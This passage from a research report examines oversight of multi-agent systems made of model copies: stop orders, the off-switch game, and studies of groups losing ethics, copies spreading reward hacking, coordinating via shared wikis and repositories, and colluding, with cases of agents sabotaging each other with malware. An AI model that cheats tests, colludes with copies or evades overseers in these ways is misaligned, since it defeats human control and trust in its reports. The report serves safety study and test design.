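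An orchestrator has no more authority over a copy than an operator has. Askell and colleagues list some actions that Claude must never take whatever an operator or user says, such as helping to attack a power grid, and an orchestrator can't permit these either. They also ask Claude not to undermine people with legitimate oversight who tell it to stop, so a copy should obey such a person even if its orchestrator has told it to finish.

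OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's instructions rank above developers', which rank above users'. Tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. This rule covers a subagent's report, which usually reaches the orchestrator as a tool result. A brief has the authority of whatever role the software gives it, such as that of a user message.

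The role assigned to a message is therefore a permission setting. If the software delivers a sibling's message to a copy as though a user had written it, the message gains authority that the sibling never had. Developers should use the user's role only for text from the user or the agent's own parent, and should label which of the two wrote it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the chain of command covers instructions that leave details open. The model should fill in those details while controlling real-world side effects. If a copy isn't told whether it may change files, this favours leaving them alone.

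Both documents describe what the developers intend, and training doesn't guarantee it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may differ from the constitution.

### Why a copy's message deserves no extra trust

An orchestrator can't tell from the weights it shares with a copy what that copy has read, so shared weights alone are a poor reason to believe the copy's report. The copy for module 12 may have found a comment that someone planted in the code to mislead AI agents, or it may have misunderstood its brief and audited the wrong folder. In either case it will probably write its report much as the orchestrator would have, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

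A message may also falsely name a copy as its sender. Hermes accepts a correction to a running subagent only from the session that started it, so an outsider who learns the subagent's ID number can't use it to give orders. Training may also make models too ready to defer. Anderson reports that OpenAI suspects its training of subagents contributed to such deference in the Hugging Face incident.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 cases when it arrived as a subagent's result, and in 18 of 39 when the same report arrived as a message from a peer. In another test, five strong models had to rely on reports from workers that an attacker had misled, and they repeated the workers' errors in 751 of 757 cases. With access to the original source, the same models made no errors in 780 cases. The test did not compare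 copies with other models, but an agent that can't see the source is unlikely to catch the error in either case.

An orchestrator should check a copy's findings against the code and be even stricter about permissions. If a copy reports that the user has approved a deletion, the copy may be mistaken, so the orchestrator should confirm the approval with the user.

### Copies or cheaper subagents

The main experiment by Wang and Mannby tested whether a strong orchestrator can protect a system whose subagents are weaker. They planted a false record among files that still contained the correct answer, and asked 180 questions about made-up facts. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the cheaper subagent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. A same-tier subagent ran on the orchestrator's own model, so it was a copy. The table shows in how many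 of the 180 answers the system adopted the false record. The false records differed between the two products, so the columns should not be used to compare the products.

| Who read the files | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator itself | 1 | 0 |
| The cheaper model working alone | 136 | 58 |
| A cheaper subagent, reporting to the orchestrator | 75 | 44 |
| A copy, reporting to the orchestrator | 0 | 1 |

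Delegation alone did little or no harm here, because the copies were as careful as the orchestrator. Having a cheaper model read the files raised the error rate from almost nothing to 42 percent in Claude Code and 24 percent in Codex. Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. That slightly overstates the risk, since Opus 5 cut Haiku's errors nearly in half, but Opus 5 was still far less safe when it delegated to Haiku than when it read the files itself.

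Part of the reason is that Haiku's reports left out a warning sign in 84 of 180 cases. Opus 5 noticed this sign every time it read the false record itself. When it relied on the reports, it adopted the false record in 54 of the 84 cases where the sign was left out. It also did so in 21 of the 96 cases where the sign was included, so even those reports didn't fully replace reading the file.

The result for copies, zero errors in 180 runs, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2 percent. In a simpler test program, GPT-5.5 made no errors when it read the files itself and six in 180 runs when it relied on a copy, a small but statistically significant increase. Copies also have the orchestrator's weaknesses. One false record fooled Sol in 172 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, and a copy of Sol would probably have done no better.

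Both products normally start copies, although Wang and Mannby describe the cheaper subagents as the defaults. Owners still have a strong reason to switch to cheaper models, which often cost a tenth as much per token. In the audit, the first reading takes 920,000 of the 1.5 million tokens. Using a model at a tenth of the price for that part would cut the total bill by about 55 percent.

The company can save some of this money without taking the whole risk. A cheaper model could read code that only the company's staff can edit, while copies of the strong model read anything outsiders can change, such as packages from other developers. The company should first test the cheaper model on code with planted flaws.

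If cheaper subagents must read untrusted files, simple precautions help. In a test with 40 runs per method, the system adopted a false record 15 times without protection. This fell to three times when the subagent had to quote the original record, once with a warning that the files might be unreliable, and zero when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. The samples are too small to rank these methods, but any of them would add little to the cost of the audit.

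### Stopping the whole tree

A stop order has to reach every descendant, and text messages between agents are an unreliable way to send it, because a message may arrive after the copy has finished or a busy parent may not pass it on. Hermes uses software instead. When a person stops a session, the software interrupts its subagents and any agents below them, starting with the lowest, and returns their unfinished work to the agents above.

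Even this order may not take effect at once. When a Hermes orchestrator stops a subagent, the subagent ends at its next step, so a command already running may finish first. An orchestrator could also mistake the interrupted copies for failures and start replacements. Stopping a tree safely therefore takes several steps:

1. Block all new subagents and scheduled jobs.
2. Find every running descendant in the software's record of who started whom, without relying on the orchestrator's account.
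3. Interrupt the agents from the bottom of the tree upwards, and save their partial results.
4. End the programs they started, and withdraw their passwords and keys.
5. Check that nothing is still running, and list any action whose outcome is uncertain.

The fourth step is necessary because a program can outlive the agent that started it. Suppose a copy starts a two-hour test in the background and then returns its report. The test is now an orphaned process, with no agent waiting for its result. By default, Hermes ends a subagent's remaining programs when the subagent finishes, and lists them for the parent. The subagent can also transfer as many as three of them to its parent, with a sentence explaining what each is for. The parent is then responsible for stopping them.

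In Hermes, subagents keep running if the user closes the desktop application or loses the connection. In ZeroClaw, a parent agent waits for its copy to finish and can't set a time limit for it, so a person or the surrounding software has to interrupt a copy that runs too long. The company should practise stopping all the agents in a small tree before it starts the audit.

Work can also continue through a new copy that takes over. After a crash, Hermes records a running subagent's outcome as unknown instead of resuming it, because the subagent may have sent an email or changed a file just before the crash. The new copy should check what has already happened before repeating anything. It should receive the stop order with the notes, or it may read the list of unfinished modules and carry on. Where copies write to shared memory, as in ZeroClaw, someone should check those notes too.

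*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes corrigibility part of the agent's design. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down, and any agents it creates should be corrigible too. Nayebi ranks deference to people and keeping the off switch working above truthfulness, limited impact and success at the task, so that no gain at the task can justify resisting shutdown. Nayebi proves that the guarantee extends to agents that start other agents, and bounds the chance of a violation when training captures the goals imperfectly. The result applies to agents with this ranking built in, but nobody has shown that current language models have it.

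The power to stop agents needs limits as well. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting instructions for the same codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some even used self-replicating malware for sabotage. A safer arrangement lets people stop any agent, lets a parent stop its descendants, and gives siblings no power over one another.

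All of this assumes that one organisation controls the whole tree. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this singular governance. If a copy in the audit passed work to another company's agent, a stop order would only be a request for that company to end the work.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

Software can stop a copy that resists, but it is safer if the copy has no reason to resist. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that would each defer to a person when alone may stop deferring when they act together.

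They start with one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how valuable the action is. Its estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows the true value u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time. The agent prefers to wait, and so counts as corrigible, if

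|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5 it is confident enough to act without asking, and below −0.5 it switches itself off.

In the paper's example, two agents each control one advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48, so either agent would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Agent 1 then expects slightly more from launching than from waiting, even if agent 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). If neither agent chooses at random, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

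An agent that waits risks the person running only the other campaign. Its choice therefore depends on how much its action adds when the other agent acts. For agent 1, this is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns, with a mean of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.4² × 2 = 0.32. The mean is above the limit for waiting, which is now only 0.32 / 2 = 0.16, so agent 1 no longer waits.

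These two agents disagree about the campaigns, but copies with similar contexts may agree about everything and still both act without asking. Suppose two copies expect each action to be worth 0.4 alone and the two actions to be worth 0.95 together. If one copy acts, the other's action adds 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5. So if each copy expects the other to act, neither will ask first.

If the value of taking both actions is exactly the sum of their separate values, agents that defer individually also defer as a group, however many there are. Agrawal and colleagues found that this result commonly fails when the values are combined in other ways.

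The model makes strong assumptions: there is one overseer, and the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Real copies can exchange messages, which might help them agree either to wait or not to wait. Language models also don't necessarily calculate expected values in this way. The theorem shows that a group can fail even when every member passes an individual test, but not how often this will happen with copies of a real model.

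An earlier model gives another reason not to rely on intuition. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) identifies beliefs under which two agents would both ask a person for guidance. But when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, an agent sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the person became less rational.

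The audit comes close to the safe case as long as the copies only read, because a report on module 3 is about equally useful whatever the copy assigned to module 9 does. If the company later asked the copies to repair the flaws, their actions would affect one another. A repair to the permission check in module 9 might break a repair in module 3 or make it unnecessary. The company could then have the software hold every change until a person approves it.

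## Testing whether a group of copies keeps the rules one copy keeps

The off-switch theorem is about idealised agents, so finding out whether copies of a real model behave worse together than alone requires an experiment. Researchers give a model the same task once as a single agent and once as a group of copies, keeping the request, rules, tools and total token budget the same. They compare results as well as conduct, because a set-up that does less work has fewer chances to break the rules and would look better on conduct alone.

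A group can break the rules more often than a single copy even if each copy behaves as it would alone, because rare lapses add up across 20 copies, as bad reports do. Testers should therefore report both the lapse rate per run, which is what the user experiences, and the lapse rate per copy, which shows whether working in a group changed the copies' behaviour.

Copies can also do harm when they all make the same reasonable-looking choice. When Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

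Developers rarely publish tests of groups of agents. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of only two kinds in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. One was a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

### The AI Organizations study

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks. The same model played every role in a group, so the agents were copies with different instructions, but the researchers chose the roles in advance. The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model.

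Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. The copies worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another, and one copy wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing, so role-playing is a less likely explanation for any difference between the group and the single agent.

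The other two tasks were software projects. One was a system for recommending news articles, where fake articles tended to attract more views. The other was a policy for deciding which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divided the work among coders, who had to approve each other's code.

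Seven models scored the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using ethical criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. The researchers assessed the software without judges, by running it and counting the views, fake articles, costs and missed cases. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

On average, the groups achieved more of the business goals but behaved less ethically. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than groups did. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored close to the maximum, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed. In a task about growing a social media business, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 on ethics and groups averaged 3.41.

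In the lending task, a bank explained that its most profitable borrowers included low-income households and minority communities that often refinanced or paid late fees. The single agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer products. The group recommended focusing on areas where households earned less than $45,000, and added a plan for documents to help the bank defend itself to regulators. The group scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics, compared with 2 and 7 for the single agent.

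A model acting as judge might give cautious language higher scores, so people also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were asked to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38. Excluding refusals, the single agents' average was 0.70. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were ethicists, so the ratings are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

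### How the groups lost the rules

The transcripts suggest two mechanisms. The first is that dividing a task narrows what each copy thinks about. Copies with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while copies with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed to the proposal without considering them.

In one run of the news task, one copy promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be fake at the top. As a result, 88 percent of the 50 recommended articles were fake, compared with 20 percent in a single agent's run. The limit was 5 percent, so the single agent also failed, though its code matched its documentation.

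Attackers can use the same mechanism deliberately. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split a cyber espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out.

The second mechanism is that objections don't change the outcome. In the consultancy tasks, other copies ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the objectors. The copy that wrote the proposal therefore heard mainly from copies willing to help. In the software tasks, reviewers deferred to their colleagues. One reviewer approved a coder's plan that would maximise misinformation, even though the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

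Anthropic found a similar weakness in an experiment with no ethical conflict. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these extra facts together showed that the other option was better. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups on the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. A copy that alone knows of a problem may therefore fail to persuade the others even when they all mean well.

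Shen, Zhu and colleagues identified their two mechanisms by reading transcripts, so they can't say how much each contributed to the gap. They also tried 90 ways of organising the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, and the structure made little difference. Simple reviews did not close the gap either, so rearranging the same copies or adding another reviewer is unlikely to be enough.

### Where the gap shrank

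The results changed considerably when Shen, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. They estimated how much lower groups scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between a group and a single agent nearly closed on two of the three kinds of task. On the news task, the gap stayed the same because both improved by 0.213, which put a group of Opus 4.5 copies about 0.07 above a single Opus 4.1 agent. Anyone choosing between models should therefore look at how often a group breaks the rules as well as how it compares with a single agent. Averages can also hide rare failures. In two consultancy tasks, about a car plant and an election, a few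 Opus 4.5 groups still scored very low on ethics.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, while most comparisons using GPT models showed none. This is weak evidence that GPT copies behave as ethically in a group as they do alone. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its groups barely functioned. The researchers also judged both models against a constitution written for Claude. When they used criteria from OpenAI's Model Spec instead, they found differences in only some tasks, including a gap of 1.4 points on lending.

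All of these models are now old, and the researchers designed the tasks to set business goals against ethics, so the study can't show how often current copies misbehave in ordinary work. It does show that a group can behave badly even when a single agent behaves well, and that the difference depends on both the model and the task.

### When one copy sees another cheat

A group can also stop following a rule because one copy breaks it and others follow its example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would always fail. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted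 as cheating, or "reward hacking", if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

Experiments 1 to 14 used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so any teammates were copies. The last three experiments showed cheats to other models as well. They measured how each model reacts to a cheat, not how a group of its copies behaves.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. This early cheating was caused by a sentence in the team instructions, not by working in a team. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 (44 percent) cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record (6 percent) cheated.

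Of the agents that saw a cheat recorded as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

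Having a teammate mattered less than it appears from these figures. Luna copied an accepted cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared in the record as a teammate's work, but also in 72 of 84 when it appeared as Luna's own earlier attempt. A lone agent that rereads its own accepted work could therefore also repeat its earlier cheats. A group adds to the risk because each copy has more work to read and learn from.

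Rejecting a cheat made later agents less likely to cheat, but many still did. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, a copy of Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them broke the rule. The rejected code still showed the next agent how to pass the test. Removing such code from the record might help, though Vaid did not test this.

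Warnings worked better when the cheat had not been labelled as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one labelled as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. Handing the new problem to a fresh copy with only the first agent's notes reduced the first rate to 39 percent and left the second at 32 percent.

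Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the unlabelled work six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

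Part of the explanation may be how hard it is to succeed honestly. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for a small amount of cheating to grow as agents learn from earlier solutions:

k × θ / u > 1

Each agent reads k solutions that passed the tests. θ is the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes honestly if none are. Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.1. On an easy task with u = 0.8, kθ/u is 0.625, and cheats become a smaller share of the passing solutions. On a hard task with u = 0.2, kθ/u is 2.5, and their share grows. Vaid's faulty tests were the extreme case, with u = 0, because no honest program could pass them.

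Hu and colleagues trained small models to cheat, then showed their work to other models. The first step was therefore usually from one model to a different one, but in the longer chains each later agent was a copy of the one before. Their ranking of models differs from Vaid's. Depending on the number of examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52 to 85 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 15 to 17 percent, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again after seeing the error messages, it cheated in up to about 30 percent of those cases, which a test limited to first attempts would have missed.

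### Ideas and hidden biases

A group of copies may also adopt a new goal, which is different from copying a shortcut. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would take up an idea and pass it on. They instructed one agent in a team of six to spread the idea, and used an automated search to find instructions that worked well. In each of their two detailed case studies, the whole team ran on one model. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 copies drifted from its coding project into planning a translator for whale calls, and a team of Gemini 3 Flash copies took up the cause of AI supremacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the AI supremacy idea.

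In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their context between meetings, so an idea could survive only in their files. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to them, even when the search targeted ways around the warning. Agents with work to do spread ideas less than idle ones, mainly because the work distracted them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

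An agent can probably recognise a strange new cause more easily than a cheat that looks like a working solution to its task. The success of these warnings is therefore weak evidence that warnings would protect equally well against cheating, where Vaid found that a warning lost most of its effect after an acceptance.

One copy can influence another through messages that contain nothing a warning could describe. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a chain. They told the first copy to favour a number such as 613, which makes this model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The copies discussed the number, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. Across ten such numbers, the last copy named lions about twice as often, on average, as it did after conversations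 about random numbers.

The bias generally weakened along the chain, and in the last copy it was statistically significant for only 3 of 10 animals. The effect on truthfulness was smaller still. In a chain of three copies, the last copy's accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower with numbers chosen to make the model less truthful than with numbers chosen to make it more truthful. Because the link between a number and an animal is specific to one model, a group of copies can pass the bias along, but a different model in the chain would probably stop it. The effect is too small to design the audit around, but it is a reason to test what copies do as well as read what they tell each other.

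### A test plan for the audit

In the audit, a bad habit can spread between copies mainly through the first reports, because the copies doing the five free searches read those reports. The company can reproduce this route with three small practice modules. An orchestrator briefs three copies, each to read one module, and a fourth copy reads their reports and then searches wherever it chooses.

The practice modules should make two rules tempting to break. One module has a critical flaw that a one-line edit would fix, but the user has said to change nothing. The software should block the edit and record the attempt. Another module contains a file that no agent can open, and an automatic completeness check requires a result for every file. An agent cheats if it invents a result instead of reporting the problem.

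All five conditions below use the same model, request, tools and total token budget.

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. One agent does the whole task | How well the model keeps the rules alone |
| 2. An orchestrator and four copies do it | The effect of splitting the task |
| 3. One agent has notes containing an accepted report with an invented result | The effect of seeing a cheat, without a group |
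| 4. The group receives the same accepted report as one of its first three | Whether cheating spreads to the free search |
| 5. As in condition 4, but with the report marked as rejected | Whether rejection is enough |

The planted report should come from a real copy that cheated. Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84.

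With 80 runs per condition, the company would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in rule-breaking from 5 to 20 percent of runs. It should count whole runs rather than individual copies, because copies in the same run share an orchestrator and often make the same mistake. If a practice run takes 30,000 tokens, all 400 runs would take 12 million, eight times the audit's budget. That much testing is reasonable for a system the company will use repeatedly or allow to edit code. For a single read-only audit, 20 runs each of conditions 2 and 4 would take 1.2 million tokens. This smaller test would easily detect an effect as strong as the one Vaid found, but if 20 runs produced no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

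For each run, the company should record:

- attempts to change files and invented results, by any agent, and whether the invented results reached the final list;
- how many objections and failed checks the copies reported, and how many reached the final list;
- how many known flaws the agents found, with refusals and unfinished runs counted separately.

A program can detect the edits and the invented results. A person who doesn't know which condition a run belongs to should judge the rest. The company should also calculate the violation rate per copy, because the audit will use 26 copies and the practice group has only four. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule and the copies fail independently, a violation will occur in about 4 percent of practice runs and 23 percent of audits.

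The company should decide before the test which results will stop deployment. Any attempt to change a file in condition 2 should stop it until someone has found the cause and a new set of runs has no such attempts. For invented results in the final list, the company might accept a rate of up to 5 percent. The 80 runs would then have to contain no invented results, because even one is compatible with a true rate of 5.8 percent.

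Other failures require changes to the design. If copies in condition 2 break rules clearly more often than the single agent, the company should repair the briefs or stop splitting that part of the task. If the single agent breaks them just as often, splitting isn't the cause, and the company needs better instructions or another model. If rule-breaking rises only in conditions 4 and 5, the orchestrator should give the free searches a list of confirmed flaws instead of the original reports. The company should then repeat the test with new practice modules, and again whenever it changes the model or the shared text of the briefs.

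## Testing for collusion between copies

Copies can also break rules by colluding, which means cooperating in ways their overseers did not authorise and would not want. For example, a copy reviewing another's audit report could approve it while knowing that half the files are missing, and the other could do the same in return.

### Teamwork, coincidence and collusion

The same act can be teamwork or collusion, depending on what the overseers allow. Reading the first reports is teamwork if the orchestrator gives them to the copies doing the free searches. But if the company wants an independent second reading of module 7, it is collusion for the second reader to take its findings from the first reader's notes.

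Correlated error involves no cooperation. Twenty copies that overlook the same login flaw, for example, would each have overlooked it alone. To distinguish correlated error from collusion, an overseer has to find out whether a copy would have acted differently if the other copies had been absent or had behaved differently. The overseer doesn't have to establish intent. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) take this view of price-fixing in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, because high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them.

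Copies can collude by sending each other messages. Earlier research, such as *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), studied hidden messages, but copies can also leave information somewhere they can all edit, such as a folder, code repository or website. Anderson reports that copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across the UK AI Security Institute's test runs, and the unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face incident worked in a similar way. Copies can also make matching choices without communicating, because they reason alike.

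### Why copies might cooperate unusually well

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that human organisations waste effort because their members want different things, and that copies of a program with a common goal would avoid this problem. Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that copies of an emulated human brain might form "superorganisms" whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. In both arguments, the copies cooperate because it doesn't matter to them which copy succeeds.

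In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer, and should therefore cooperate. His argument could apply to copies of an agent, since it requires only that they reason alike and know it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) connects it with evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Under causal decision theory, each player should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's.

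The main objection is that copies share weights but usually get their goals from their contexts. If two competing copies are both told "Maximise your profit", they have opposing interests, because "your" refers to a different copy in each context. Different contexts can also lead copies to different answers, which weakens Hofstadter's argument.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that two explanations for why an agent helps a copy of itself lead to different predictions. An agent that cares about its group for the group's own sake should keep helping even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while one that helps only because they share a goal should stop when their interests diverge.

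### When to expect a twin to match

Suppose two copies have each skipped some files, and each reviews the other's report. A copy earns 2 points if its own report passes and 1 point for exposing the other's omission. It therefore gets 3 points if only it exposes the other, 2 if neither exposes the other, 1 if both do, and 0 if only the other copy does.

| | The other copy stays silent | The other copy reports |
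|---|---|---|
| This copy stays silent | 2 | 0 |
| This copy reports | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which reporting counts as "defecting". The user wants both copies to report, and if both stay silent, they are colluding. Reporting earns a copy one more point whatever the other does, so a copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will report.

A copy that reasons as Hofstadter did needs two probabilities. Let s be the chance that its twin stays silent if it stays silent, and r the chance that its twin reports if it reports. Silence is worth 2s points on average and reporting is worth 3 − 2r, so silence pays if

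s + r > 1.5

If the two probabilities are equal, each must exceed 0.75. If the twin is certain to report whenever this copy reports (r = 1), s only has to exceed 0.5.

A high rate of agreement is not enough. Suppose every copy reports 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two copies then match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of cases, but s is 0.05 and r is 0.95. They add up to 1, as they always do when choices are independent, so reporting is better.

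Now suppose the wording of the shared instructions inclines copies towards silence in half of tasks and towards reporting in the other half, and each copy follows this inclination 95 percent of the time. The copies again match in 90.5 percent of cases, but s and r are now both 0.905, so silence is worth 1.81 points and reporting 1.19.

A copy should treat its own choice as evidence of what another copy will choose only if something they share determines both choices. If it can already tell which option the instructions lead it to favor, its choice gives it no further evidence about the other copy's. The two choices are also less closely linked if only one copy has a warning in its context.

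Kundu and colleagues tested whether models reason in this way. They had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, which they first did at between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100 percent.

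Each rate comes from only ten answers, and the models were told that the other player was similar, not that it was a copy. Their written reasoning mostly cited their own gain, so the results are better evidence for Hofstadter's mechanism than for loyalty. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when they were told that the similarity score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. An attacker could therefore use an unsupported claim of similarity to get such models to cooperate.

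According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 linked greater capability with attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Cooperation between copies may therefore increase as models improve. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, across 276 pairings of 23 models, those with similar internal activity cooperated more in games such as guessing a word from a hint. The pairings appear to include each model playing itself, since 23 models can form only 253 pairs of different models. But similar models may predict each other better, which would help them in these games even if they did not favour each other.

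### Copies that find each other

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguished answers that match by coincidence from answers that match deliberately. They asked people and 16 models to name things such as a letter or a city. In one version any valid answer earned the reward, in another the answer had to match a partner's, and in a third it had to differ. When the answers had to match, two copies of a model succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two people. When the answers had to differ, copies still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

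Copies agreed more often than people even when matching earned nothing, so some of their success at matching needed no reasoning about the partner. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on its choices. Anthropic saw similar coincidences in its own experiments. When 30 agents running on one model started a software project at the same time, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

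Such coincidences can let copies share forbidden information. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on a public wiki that AI agents had used against their developers' intentions. In the game, 2 to 128 copies take the same four-question quiz about the share of workers in construction jobs in four US states. The answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. Each copy has two of the answers in its private notes, and the rules forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's.

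The copies can all edit a wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages. A copy can find an answer there only by guessing the exact title under which another copy posted it. A title that both copies arrive at independently is a Schelling point, a choice that people make in common without communicating because it stands out.

Tan and colleagues measured

collusion rate = forbidden answers found and used / chances to do so

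The average across five models rose from 17 percent with 2 copies to 39 percent with 16 and 56 percent with 128. At 128 copies, individual models ranged from 13 percent (Qwen3-32B) to 93 percent (Gemma 3 27B). The difference came mainly from how often copies posted their answers.

The rate rises with the number of copies because a seeker needs only one match. If each of h copies has an independent chance π of having posted the answer under the title that the seeker tries, the seeker finds it with probability

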